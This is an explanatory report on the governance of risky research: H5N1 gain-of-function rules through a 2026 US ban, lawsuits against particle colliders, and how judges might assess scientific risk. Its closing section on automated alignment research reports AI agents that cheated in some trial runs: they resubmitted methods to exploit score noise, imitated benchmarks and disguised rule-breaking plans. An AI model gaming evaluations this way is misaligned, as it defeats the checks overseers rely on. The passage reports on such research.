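If q is 1 in 100 and the research would prevent a thousandth of the harm, then q × r is 1 in 100,000, and the research is worthwhile only if it causes a pandemic less often than once in 100,000 years. If it would prevent a tenth of the harm, the limit rises to once in 1,000 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute about surveillance mattered so much. The researchers had good grounds for saying q was above zero, but they gave no estimate of r or e, and neither did the NSABB or the participants in Geneva. The critics had no figures either, so their doubts could not show that the research should stop for good.

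### Why the review came so late

According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH did not know that the results had dual-use implications until the researchers submitted their manuscripts. But at a National Academies workshop in May 2012, the biologist Roger Brent pointed out that scientists had been saying publicly since at least 2004 that they wanted to make H5N1 transmissible between humans. A funder could have asked for a safety review because of that goal alone, without knowing whether anyone would achieve it.

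By late 2011 the experiments had been done, so it was too late to decide the most useful question, whether to do them at all. Destroying the viruses would not have destroyed the knowledge of how to make them, and a growing number of scientists had seen the papers. Fidler noted that the US government was also in the awkward position of recommending censorship of research it had approved and paid for. With few options left, the reviewers spent much of their time on redaction, which could at best have slowed the spread of the information.

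The NSABB acknowledged the problem in its March findings, writing that reviewers should identify dual-use concerns early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. A new US policy, released as the board met, required federal agencies to look for such concerns in the projects they funded or were considering. NIH reviewed 785 projects that used the pathogens and toxins covered by the policy. It classed ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of which involved influenza.

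## How has risky pathogen research been governed since the pause?

When the influenza researchers ended their pause in January 2013, those who depended on NIH money were still waiting for U.S. rules. *Regulating Dangerous Research* (Yandell) reported that the government released two documents on 21 February. The new funding conditions applied to H5N1 and 14 other agents, according to *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013).

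Officials have rewritten the rules several times since the 2012 pause, and each time they have had to decide which experiments count as dangerous. In 2012, scientists paused work meant to make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause did not cover experiments that might do so by accident, or the same experiments on other viruses.

| Date | Research covered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
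| February 2013 | Experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Special review before funding |
| October 2014 | Experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | No new federal funds |
| December 2017 | Enhancing a pathogen that is likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious disease in people | Review by a panel in the health department |
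| May 2024 | As in 2017, but moderate disease is enough, and weakening people's existing immunity also counts | Review by the institution, the funder and its department |
| May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin | Suspension of federal funds |
| July 2026 | The same, defined by seven outcomes | Ban on federal funds, with a new board to review uncertain cases |

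The 2013 framework addressed one complaint about the H5N1 affair by requiring the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to judge an experiment before funding it. An experiment had to meet seven conditions, including that the virus could plausibly evolve in nature and that there was no safer way to answer the same question. But the framework covered only H5N1, and HHS had to extend it within months when another bird flu, H7N9, began to infect people in China.

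WHO held its promised consultation on dual-use research in Geneva that same February, but the meeting produced no binding rules for any country. In September 2022 WHO published a *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, which covers laboratory safety, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research. It offers principles and checklists to governments, funders, researchers and publishers, none of whom have to follow them. The framework could help a country with no rules of its own write some, but it could not have settled a disagreement like the one between Canada and the Netherlands over containment for H5N1.

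### The accidents of 2014

Three incidents at US government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014, though nobody fell ill in any of them. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrongly believed that some anthrax bacteria were dead and sent them to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live ones. Dozens of people may have been exposed. Staff at another CDC laboratory had contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to a poultry research laboratory, where the chickens died. Government scientists clearing out a storeroom on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

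None of these accidents involved a virus that researchers deliberately made more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) calls the accidents unrelated to the H5N1 studies, though both led to the funding pause that October. The accidents mattered to the debate over such studies because supporters had relied on the quality of the best laboratories in making their case, and the CDC's were supposed to be among the best.

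The government had expected to lift the pause within a year, but it took more than three.

### How likely is an escape?

During the pause, scientists tried to supply the number that had been missing in 2012, the chance that such research would itself cause a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby published the best-known estimate in the journal *mBio* in December 2014. It has three steps:

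1. US laboratories working with dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3 had reported four infections of staff in about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year). That is a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year.
2. If the infection were a new, transmissible influenza, models of epidemics suggested a 5% to 60% chance that it would spread around the world. Multiplying gives 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 at the low end and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012 at the high end, or roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
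3. Multiplying by the possible death toll gives an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

Ron Fouchier replied that these were the wrong laboratories and pathogens. His staff worked in an enhanced facility, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and could be treated and isolated after an accident. He reduced the probability for each precaution and concluded that an escape from his laboratory would take billions of years to occur.

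Fouchier's figure is much harder to believe than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, though he was right that an average over many laboratories may be unfair to a good one. His figure is right only if his precautions would fail independently and he left nothing out. In the CDC accident, the poultry researchers received H5N1 when they had asked for a different virus, and no calculation about protective clothing or vaccines would have included that mistake.

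The estimate also affects whether the research is worth doing. Suppose again that a natural H5N1 pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year. If the research would prevent only a thousandth of the harm, even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk from a single laboratory is ten times too high to justify it. If it would prevent a tenth of the harm, one laboratory would be justified across most of their range, but ten would be justified only at the very bottom.

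The government commissioned its own assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which delivered more than 1,000 pages in 2016. The firm modelled how a laboratory accident could lead to an infection, a local outbreak and global spread. It lacked good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so it mainly compared altered viruses with the natural strains that laboratories already handled. It found that some alterations, such as making a coronavirus more transmissible, would clearly raise the risk, while many others would add little. The firm assessed the benefits of the research qualitatively.

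A funder can use this kind of comparison to identify which experiments deserve the most attention, but not to judge whether any of them is safe enough, because that depends on how risky the natural strain is. The NSABB used the assessment when it advised in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

The data have not improved much. Laboratories report some incidents to federal agencies, depending on the pathogen and the source of funds, and others to nobody outside the institution. The Congressional Research Service found that no single repository collects the reports. It also found that some researchers doubt any assessment could reliably settle whether the benefits exceed the risks, while others reply that other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data. The second group has the better argument, provided the assessors show how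 uncertain the result is, because somebody still has to decide whether to fund the work even if nobody estimates the risk.

### The panel that reviewed almost nothing

In January 2017 the White House told agencies what a review process should look like. In December HHS adopted one, called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), and ended the pause. If a funder such as NIH thought proposed research would create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, it referred the proposal to an HHS panel. No other agency set up such a review.

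The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. Very little research may have been dangerous enough to qualify, or the funders, who decided which experiments to refer to the panel, may have read the definition narrowly.

Outsiders could not tell which, because HHS published neither the panel's assessments nor how many proposals researchers withdrew after a referral. HHS argued that confidentiality protects applicants and lets reviewers be frank. The public learned from a news story in *Science* in February 2019 that the panel had approved new H5N1 work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* that the government was funding dangerous experiments without explaining why. Details of a method might need to stay secret, but that is a poor reason to withhold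 the judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The hardest argument over the definition concerned bat coronaviruses. In a study that NIH funded through the EcoHealth Alliance, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1. (A spike protein helps a virus attach to a cell.) The altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have stopped this work and that the 2017 panel should have reviewed it. Others replied that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly concluded that neither policy applied.

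Both sides had a case, because the 2014 pause covered experiments that could "reasonably" be expected to enhance a virus, and people can reasonably disagree about a virus that nobody has built yet. NIH both funded the project and decided whether it needed outside review. That dual role was a weakness in the process, whether or not research had anything to do with the origin of COVID-19, which remains disputed.

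### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

COVID-19 exposed another problem with the 2017 definition, which required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The virus killed a small share of those it infected but caused a global disaster because it infected so many. In 2022 the government's advisers drafted a wider definition that would no longer require a high fatality rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*.

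The White House adopted much of this in May 2024. It also merged the rules for enhanced pathogens with those for other dual-use research, and extended the dual-use rules to every pathogen and toxin on the government's list of the most dangerous ones. The policy was still narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that "the transparency is far from transparent." Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who has often warned against impeding useful research, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

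The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and set a 120-day deadline for a new policy. NIH withdrew its instructions on the 2024 policy, but no other agency told institutions what to do in the first days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other scientists thought it was vague enough to cover low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

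NIH paused 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese translation of a *Science* article in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so few people expect it to cause an explosive pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. The replacement policy took more than 14 months, and the suspension continued throughout.

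### What the US government banned in 2026

The new rules, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), are dated 20 July. Earlier policies had required extra review for the riskiest work. This one forbids federal agencies to fund it at all. An experiment is dangerous gain-of-function research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

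- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or more able to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses.

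A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of these outcomes but has not met the definition for the ban. Agencies may fund it after a review. One example might be a study of how influenza could escape a new antibody treatment.

1. Before applying, she decides whether the experiment could make the virus resistant to treatment and whether serious harm might follow. She states her answer in writing.
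2. If the answer is yes, she and a committee at her university weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding her, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays outside the ban.
3. A new independent review body, which serves the whole government, examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The agency decides. If it funds the work and the virus later looks likely to meet the definition for the ban, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

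A researcher or institution that makes a false statement, or fails to recognise and report such a result, can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The new body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers answered no. This improves on the 2017 process, in which nobody outside the funding agency routinely looked at the cases it had decided not to refer.

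The funding agencies set up the review body, some of its members will be officials, and it can only make recommendations. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, was therefore only partly right when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer judge their own work. Still, the government must publish the members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must report each year on its recommendations. The public knew much less about the earlier panel. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2025 would create a more powerful board, whose vote would decide whether an agency could fund a project.

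The agencies had 90 days, until October, to create the body and 120 days, until November, to issue guidance, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, until January 2027. Searches in early December found neither the guidance nor the names of any members, but recent documents can be slow to appear. The delay matters to the researchers whose projects NIH halted in 2025, because NIH told them in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that their work would stay paused until the agency's own requirements were ready.

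### Too permissive or too restrictive?

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) defended the ban by arguing that this research can endanger American lives. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said the policy could turn out to be anything "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials implement it.

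The text supports him. According to a footnote to the definition, readers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm. If that weighing is part of the definition, an experiment with large enough benefits is not "dangerous" and the ban does not cover it, so an enthusiastic agency could approve a great deal. If the weighing is not part of the definition, the ban applies however useful the work might be. The threshold for "potential" research is also vague. Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and nobody has said whether that means 1% or 20%.

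The seven outcomes are also broad. Tuberculosis researchers often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works, which fits the third outcome. Whether the ban applies then depends only on whether "significant negative societal consequences" could follow, and a cautious university lawyer and a tuberculosis specialist might disagree about that.

Gronvall told Reardon that she thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. She added that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will do, which is why they do it. This is a strong objection to punishing people for failing to foresee a result, but a weaker one to advance review, because the same uncertainty makes some of these experiments risky.

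Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training and not risk prohibiting research that helps to treat disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked what gap another committee would fill (Martonicz, 2026, *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*). In the Wuhan dispute, nobody independent of the funder had to check how it applied the definition, which is one gap a committee could fill. That gap does not justify halting antibody studies, though, and the agencies could have reduced the damage by publishing clear examples of what they would and would not fund before they suspended anything.

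### Research beyond the reach of a funder

All of these policies work mainly through federal money. A 2023 study by Gryphon Scientific, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that the private sector does about a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States. Laws on the most dangerous listed agents also apply to companies, but the gain-of-function policies did not. The 2025 order called for a strategy on research done without federal funds by 1 November 2025. No strategy had appeared by that date, according to *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

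The 2026 policy covers a little more research. A university that takes federal life sciences money must check all its research against the definitions and report privately funded work that meets them. The government strongly encourages the university to plan how to stop that work, but does not require it to stop. It only encourages companies with no federal funding to comply, and warns that ignoring this may count against a later application. The U.S. Government acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation, and has left the question to a working group. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is also outside the ban unless it involves a foreign entity that the government has listed as a concern.

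NIH has used its grants to influence whole institutions before. Its recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar, apply to all recombinant DNA research at a university NIH supports, including experiments NIH doesn't fund. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would replace those guidelines with rules covering every biological hazard and cut paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, 2026).

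The United States has less control over research abroad. It can refuse to fund it, and the new policy bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern and requires agencies to check safety oversight elsewhere. But Fouchier was ready in 2013 to restart the part of his work that did not depend on NIH, and a laboratory supported by its own government can still work without American funding today. The Congressional Research Service warns that an American ban might move experiments to countries with fewer restrictions. How often that happens is unknown, but a virus that escaped there would be as dangerous as one that escaped in the United States.

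## Could anyone outside the laboratories have stopped the experiments?

NIH could influence recombinant DNA research because it paid for most of it. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paid for none of it but could restrict work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because both were in the city, and a city can act to protect its residents' health. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for work at P3, the second-highest grade of containment. Some of its own scientists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, supported them. He opened a public hearing on 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted to halt all P3 and P4 work in the city for three months, and it later extended the halt. Both universities complied, and less hazardous work continued.

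The city then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, an engineer, a man who ran a heating-oil business, and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. The board heard scientists on both sides over several months and had them question each other in a session resembling a trial. In January 1977 it recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions such as better training and more testing of the host bacteria. In February the council passed an ordinance along these lines and banned P4 work.

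The board probably prevented little harm, because the extra precautions were modest and biologists soon learned that the danger was smaller than people had feared. The ordinance had more effect on who had to follow the rules. It legally bound everyone in Cambridge, including the biotechnology companies that arrived a few years later, whereas NIH's guidelines bound only institutions that took its money. New York and Maryland also passed laws, but Congress never did.

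### The lawsuits against the colliders

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped start the argument about RHIC, sued in 1999 and 2000 to keep that collider from running. The collider was already operating when a court dismissed the case in 2001. The US government could hardly deny responsibility for RHIC, which it owned. But people can sue the government only where it has agreed to be sued, and Johnson argues that gaps in the main statutes allowing such suits leave agencies free to judge the risks of their own experiments.

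In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, who called himself a researcher in "Time Theory", sued the Department of Energy in Hawaii over the LHC. They had no lawyer and relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions in advance. The United States had contributed $531 million to the LHC, less than a tenth of its cost. Judge Helen Gillmor decided that this did not make the collider a major federal action, and dismissed *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* that September for lack of jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that the plaintiffs take it to politicians. As Johnson points out, even a victory would have achieved little, because the Act would only have required a pause while officials wrote a report.

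An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 for lack of standing. To have standing in a US federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm was not such an injury. They added that the US government had only observer status at CERN, so its failure to produce an environmental report would not be the cause if the LHC destroyed the Earth.

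European plaintiffs also failed to stop the LHC. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because CERN had legal immunity. That August the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to halt the LHC, in a short email that gave no reasons. A German woman living in Zurich asked Germany's courts to make the government use its membership of CERN to stop the collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010. It said that she had not given a coherent account of how the damage would happen, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough, however large the feared harm. Of all these courts, it came closest to addressing the scientific dispute, but it examined only whether she had presented an arguable case, not whether CERN's safety argument was right.

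### What CERN's immunity means

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation. Such bodies usually have immunity so that the host country cannot control an organisation that belongs to many countries. CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France protect it from lawsuits in their courts, and its grounds and archives from entry or seizure. In return, CERN must offer some way of settling private disputes, such as arbitration, but it has wide freedom to choose the form. In 2009, Johnson found no sign that any of the LHC's opponents had asked for arbitration, and he thought arbitration might well be pointless.

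He thought American courts might offer a way around the immunity, which he believed did not apply there. Fermilab, a laboratory in Illinois, was due to handle about an eighth of the LHC's data, and he argued that this gave Illinois courts power over CERN. Nobody tested the argument. Even if an American judge had ordered CERN to stop, the judge would have had no way to shut down a machine near Geneva.

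That left the governments of CERN's member states. They could have stopped the LHC at any time, since each state has one vote on CERN's Council, which decides most questions by simple majority. Politicians had cancelled a collider before. In October 1993, the US Congress abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which would have been almost three times as energetic as the LHC, after spending $2 billion on it. The project's cost was a major reason, and Congress was not acting out of fear of a disaster.

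### An export licence for a scientific paper

The Dutch government had a more practical power over Ron Fouchier's H5N1 study. European Union rules require a licence to export certain goods and knowledge that could help somebody make weapons, and they cover dangerous pathogens. *Science* is an American journal, so the government held that sending it the final manuscript would be an export. Fouchier objected and at first talked of publishing without permission. In April 2012 he applied under protest, and the government granted the licence within days.

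Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that neither exemption applied, reasoning that the study had a practical aim and that Fouchier had combined published methods in a new way. An appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in July 2015, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

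The government therefore prevailed in this case, but the law remained unclear for later virologists. The export rules also applied only late in the research. An official could have used them to keep the methods out of a journal, at least for a time, but they gave nobody a say over whether Fouchier should make the virus.

### How could a judge assess physics?

If a US court did have jurisdiction over a collider, the plaintiffs would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the experiment until the trial is over. A hearing can take place ten days after the defendant receives notice. Under one common test, the plaintiffs must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would cause much greater hardship than granting it. Destroying the world would be a greater hardship than any delay to physics, so the decision would depend on whether the questions are serious.

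American judges have occasionally stopped an activity because of a small chance of disaster. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a case about a Kentucky coal company whose mining might send part of a mountain onto a railway. The lower court had refused to intervene because a slide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals judges reversed that decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But people understand landslides from experience, whereas few outside the field could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper on black holes.

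Johnson found that the usual legal tools do not help much. A judge can normally prefer the expert with less to gain, but almost every expert on the LHC feared either for a career or for the planet. Cost-benefit analysis does no better. The judge and scholar Richard Posner tried it on RHIC, taking the chance of disaster as 1 in 10 million a year and the cost of human extinction, discounted to present value, as $500 trillion. Over ten years, the expected loss is 10⁻⁶ × $500 trillion = $500 million. He put the research benefits at $2.1 billion and the costs of building and running the machine at $1.7 billion, so the net result was

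$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.1 billion.

Posner admitted that he had plucked the yearly benefit "out of the air". Johnson raised it from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. The same calculation then gave a gain of $1.1 billion. The method cannot be used to decide a case, because such small changes can turn a loss into a large gain.

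Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine how far the safety assessment deserves trust. They would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might be faulty, whether the reviewers might have been credulous or neglectful, and whether the reviewers were open to bias or influence. He applied these four questions to CERN's 2008 review.

Johnson would trust a theoretical idea less if it is new and physicists are still arguing about it. CERN's John Ellis called microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject", and physicists had changed their main argument for safety twice in nine years. A judge should give this some weight, but less than Johnson does, because Giddings and Mangano had deliberately allowed for the possibility that evaporation, the most disputed part of the theory, was wrong.

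A judge can look for faulty work without redoing it by counting the assumptions, checking how complicated the reasoning is, and asking where the data came from. Johnson noticed that for five of the eight white dwarfs, Giddings and Mangano cited a single observational paper from 2007. If that paper was wrong, only three stars would be left. The astronomers who measured those stars also did not know that anyone would use their figures to judge the safety of a machine. Three sound examples might still be enough, since by Giddings and Mangano's calculation even one suitable star should have collected many black holes. But Johnson is right that the published assurances did not show readers how few observations would have to be wrong for the argument to fail.

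Credulity and neglect cover honest mistakes that people make because of the group they belong to. Johnson draws on the psychologist Irving Janis, who found that groups tend to reason badly when they are close-knit, cut off from outsiders, and led by people who already prefer one answer. The LHC made up nearly all of CERN's programme, so the preferred answer was obvious. In a talk to staff in August 2008, Ellis asked anyone who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded them that he was holding a laser. Johnson takes this as a hint that dissent was unwelcome, but a joke is weak evidence of that. A later remark is stronger evidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that *Physics World* quoted Ellis in 2010 as saying that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion", although he accepted that the public could expect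 CERN to show that its arguments were valid. Johnson would want a court to question the staff under oath and see what they had said privately.

The case for bias is the strongest, because CERN's own theorists wrote the group's report. Johnson compares this to a drug company selling a medicine because five of its employees say it is safe. A judge should give CERN some credit for the Scientific Policy Committee's second opinion, but less than for an outside opinion.

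He thought the overall result looked "unpromising for CERN", yet he said he was agnostic about whether a judge should stop the LHC. That position is sensible because the four questions assess CERN's safety review, not the safety of the collider itself. A biased panel can still be right, and the natural remedy for bias is a better panel. A court that found CERN's review inadequate could have required an independent one before the collider reached full energy.

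### Johnson's later work

Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, adds a fifth question, about fraud, but stresses that nothing suggests any dishonesty in CERN's safety work. He also says that the whole method must allow either side to win, because a test that no plaintiff could pass would put scientists above the law, and research at the frontier would end if every plaintiff could pass it.

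As another check, he suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall considered the danger from LHC black holes negligible, but when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events. Such a comparison can expose a double standard, though bankers and physicists may deserve different amounts of trust.

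Johnson is less persuasive when he cites Brookhaven's "comfortable margin of error" as evidence that physicists will accept a 1 in 10,000 risk to the planet. He contrasts this with US agencies, which often treat a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as borderline when it threatens a single person. But the Brookhaven panel more likely misread its own calculation than decided that such a risk was acceptable.

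Johnson also tried a route outside the courts. In early 2014, he and Michael Baram, a law professor at Boston University, wrote an opinion article for the International Business Times about a commission Congress had just created to study whether the national laboratories were worth their cost. They asked the commission to examine RHIC's safety too. The collider had already run longer than its planned ten years, and upgrades were about to let it produce collisions at 20 times the rate in the original design. Ten years at that rate would raise the Brookhaven panel's upper bound on the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. The next run would also use low energies, at which physicists thought strangelets were more likely. Two years later, Johnson still knew of no new safety assessment.

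### Would judges and councillors block harmless research?

The obvious objection is that lay people cannot tell a real danger from an invented one. The German Constitutional Court worried that if judges took every warning seriously, opponents could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning. Large laboratories usually assess their own experiments, so even someone with an unfounded warning could reasonably argue that almost any of them was biased.

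Johnson replies that physicists have no special ability to estimate a risk once the chance of a mistake in their argument exceeds the risk they calculate, while judges are experienced at spotting conflicts of interest. This answers half of the objection, because his questions help a judge decide how far to trust the laboratory but not how to tell serious critics from hopeless ones. The German court's requirement that a plaintiff give a coherent account of the harm would help with that. It would exclude a plaintiff who merely distrusted physicists, but Rainer Plaga might have met it, since he described a specific mechanism and calculated its effects.

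The Cambridge board is good evidence that lay people will not always forbid research. Its members studied the subject for months and then let the research resume. The process delayed the more hazardous experiments by about seven months. The councillors had handed the question to people with time to study it, so they did not have to understand plasmids in a single evening.

Courts have delayed harmless research at least once. In 1984 a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying a potato field with bacteria that they had genetically altered to protect plants from frost. An appeals court upheld the order in 1985, and the trial finally went ahead in 1987, though the lawsuit caused only part of the delay. The bacteria caused no known harm. The judge could rule without knowing whether they were dangerous, because NIH had approved the trial without properly assessing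 its environmental effects, as the law required. The plaintiffs in Hawaii invoked the same law and lost, largely because no American agency was in charge of the LHC.

### Whose conduct changed?

The Cambridge council had the clearest effect. Harvard and MIT stopped some experiments when it asked them to, and every laboratory in the city then had to follow its rules. The Dutch government made one virologist apply for a licence, and might have delayed his paper by refusing it. The judges in the collider cases changed nothing at either laboratory.

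CERN set up its 2007 safety group after questions from journalists and the public, who had no legal power over it. The group's work produced a much better argument than the one CERN had been relying on. But CERN chose who would answer the questions, and nobody outside could have made it wait for the answer before starting the experiments.

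## How does automated alignment research differ from a collider or a virus?

Brookhaven's panel reviewed a specific, finished machine for colliding gold nuclei. Reviewers of automated alignment research would instead have to approve a process in which AI systems choose experiments, run them and judge the results. The company would then use those results to train stronger systems and to decide how far to trust them.

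Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried a small version of this. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct ten known faults in an early, partly trained copy of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the copy's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. People had chosen the faults and the audit, and Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. A reviewer would want to know which of these decisions Anthropic planned to hand over to a model next.

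### How much AI research do AI systems already do?

In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged, in *When AI builds itself*, that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can fully build their own successors. In July OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention this in its 81-page system card, which describes the models and their safety tests.

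The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks looking at internal performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

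In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much extra labour a doubling implies. Computing power for training also drives progress but has not sped up in the same way, so she reckons that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen to between four (2²) and nine (3²) times its earlier level. She raises this to about ten because each discovery takes more work than the last. If this very uncertain estimate is right, an outside reviewer who still works at the old speed has about a tenth as much time to examine each piece of research.

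METR measured how quickly the models become more capable, and nobody has a comparable figure for alignment research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because researchers get quicker and clearer feedback on capability.

### What have the trials found?

Chen and colleagues' main experiment is the most encouraging trial on alignment in particular. For each of the ten faults, they ran five Opus 4.8 agents in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a rise from 60% to 80% would score (80 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five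 benchmarks. A method that scored 0.5 on one benchmark and 0 on another would get √(0.5 × 0) = 0 overall, so an agent could not succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

For all ten faults, the best method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

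The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted a method unchanged, hoping that random variation would improve its score. In other runs, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

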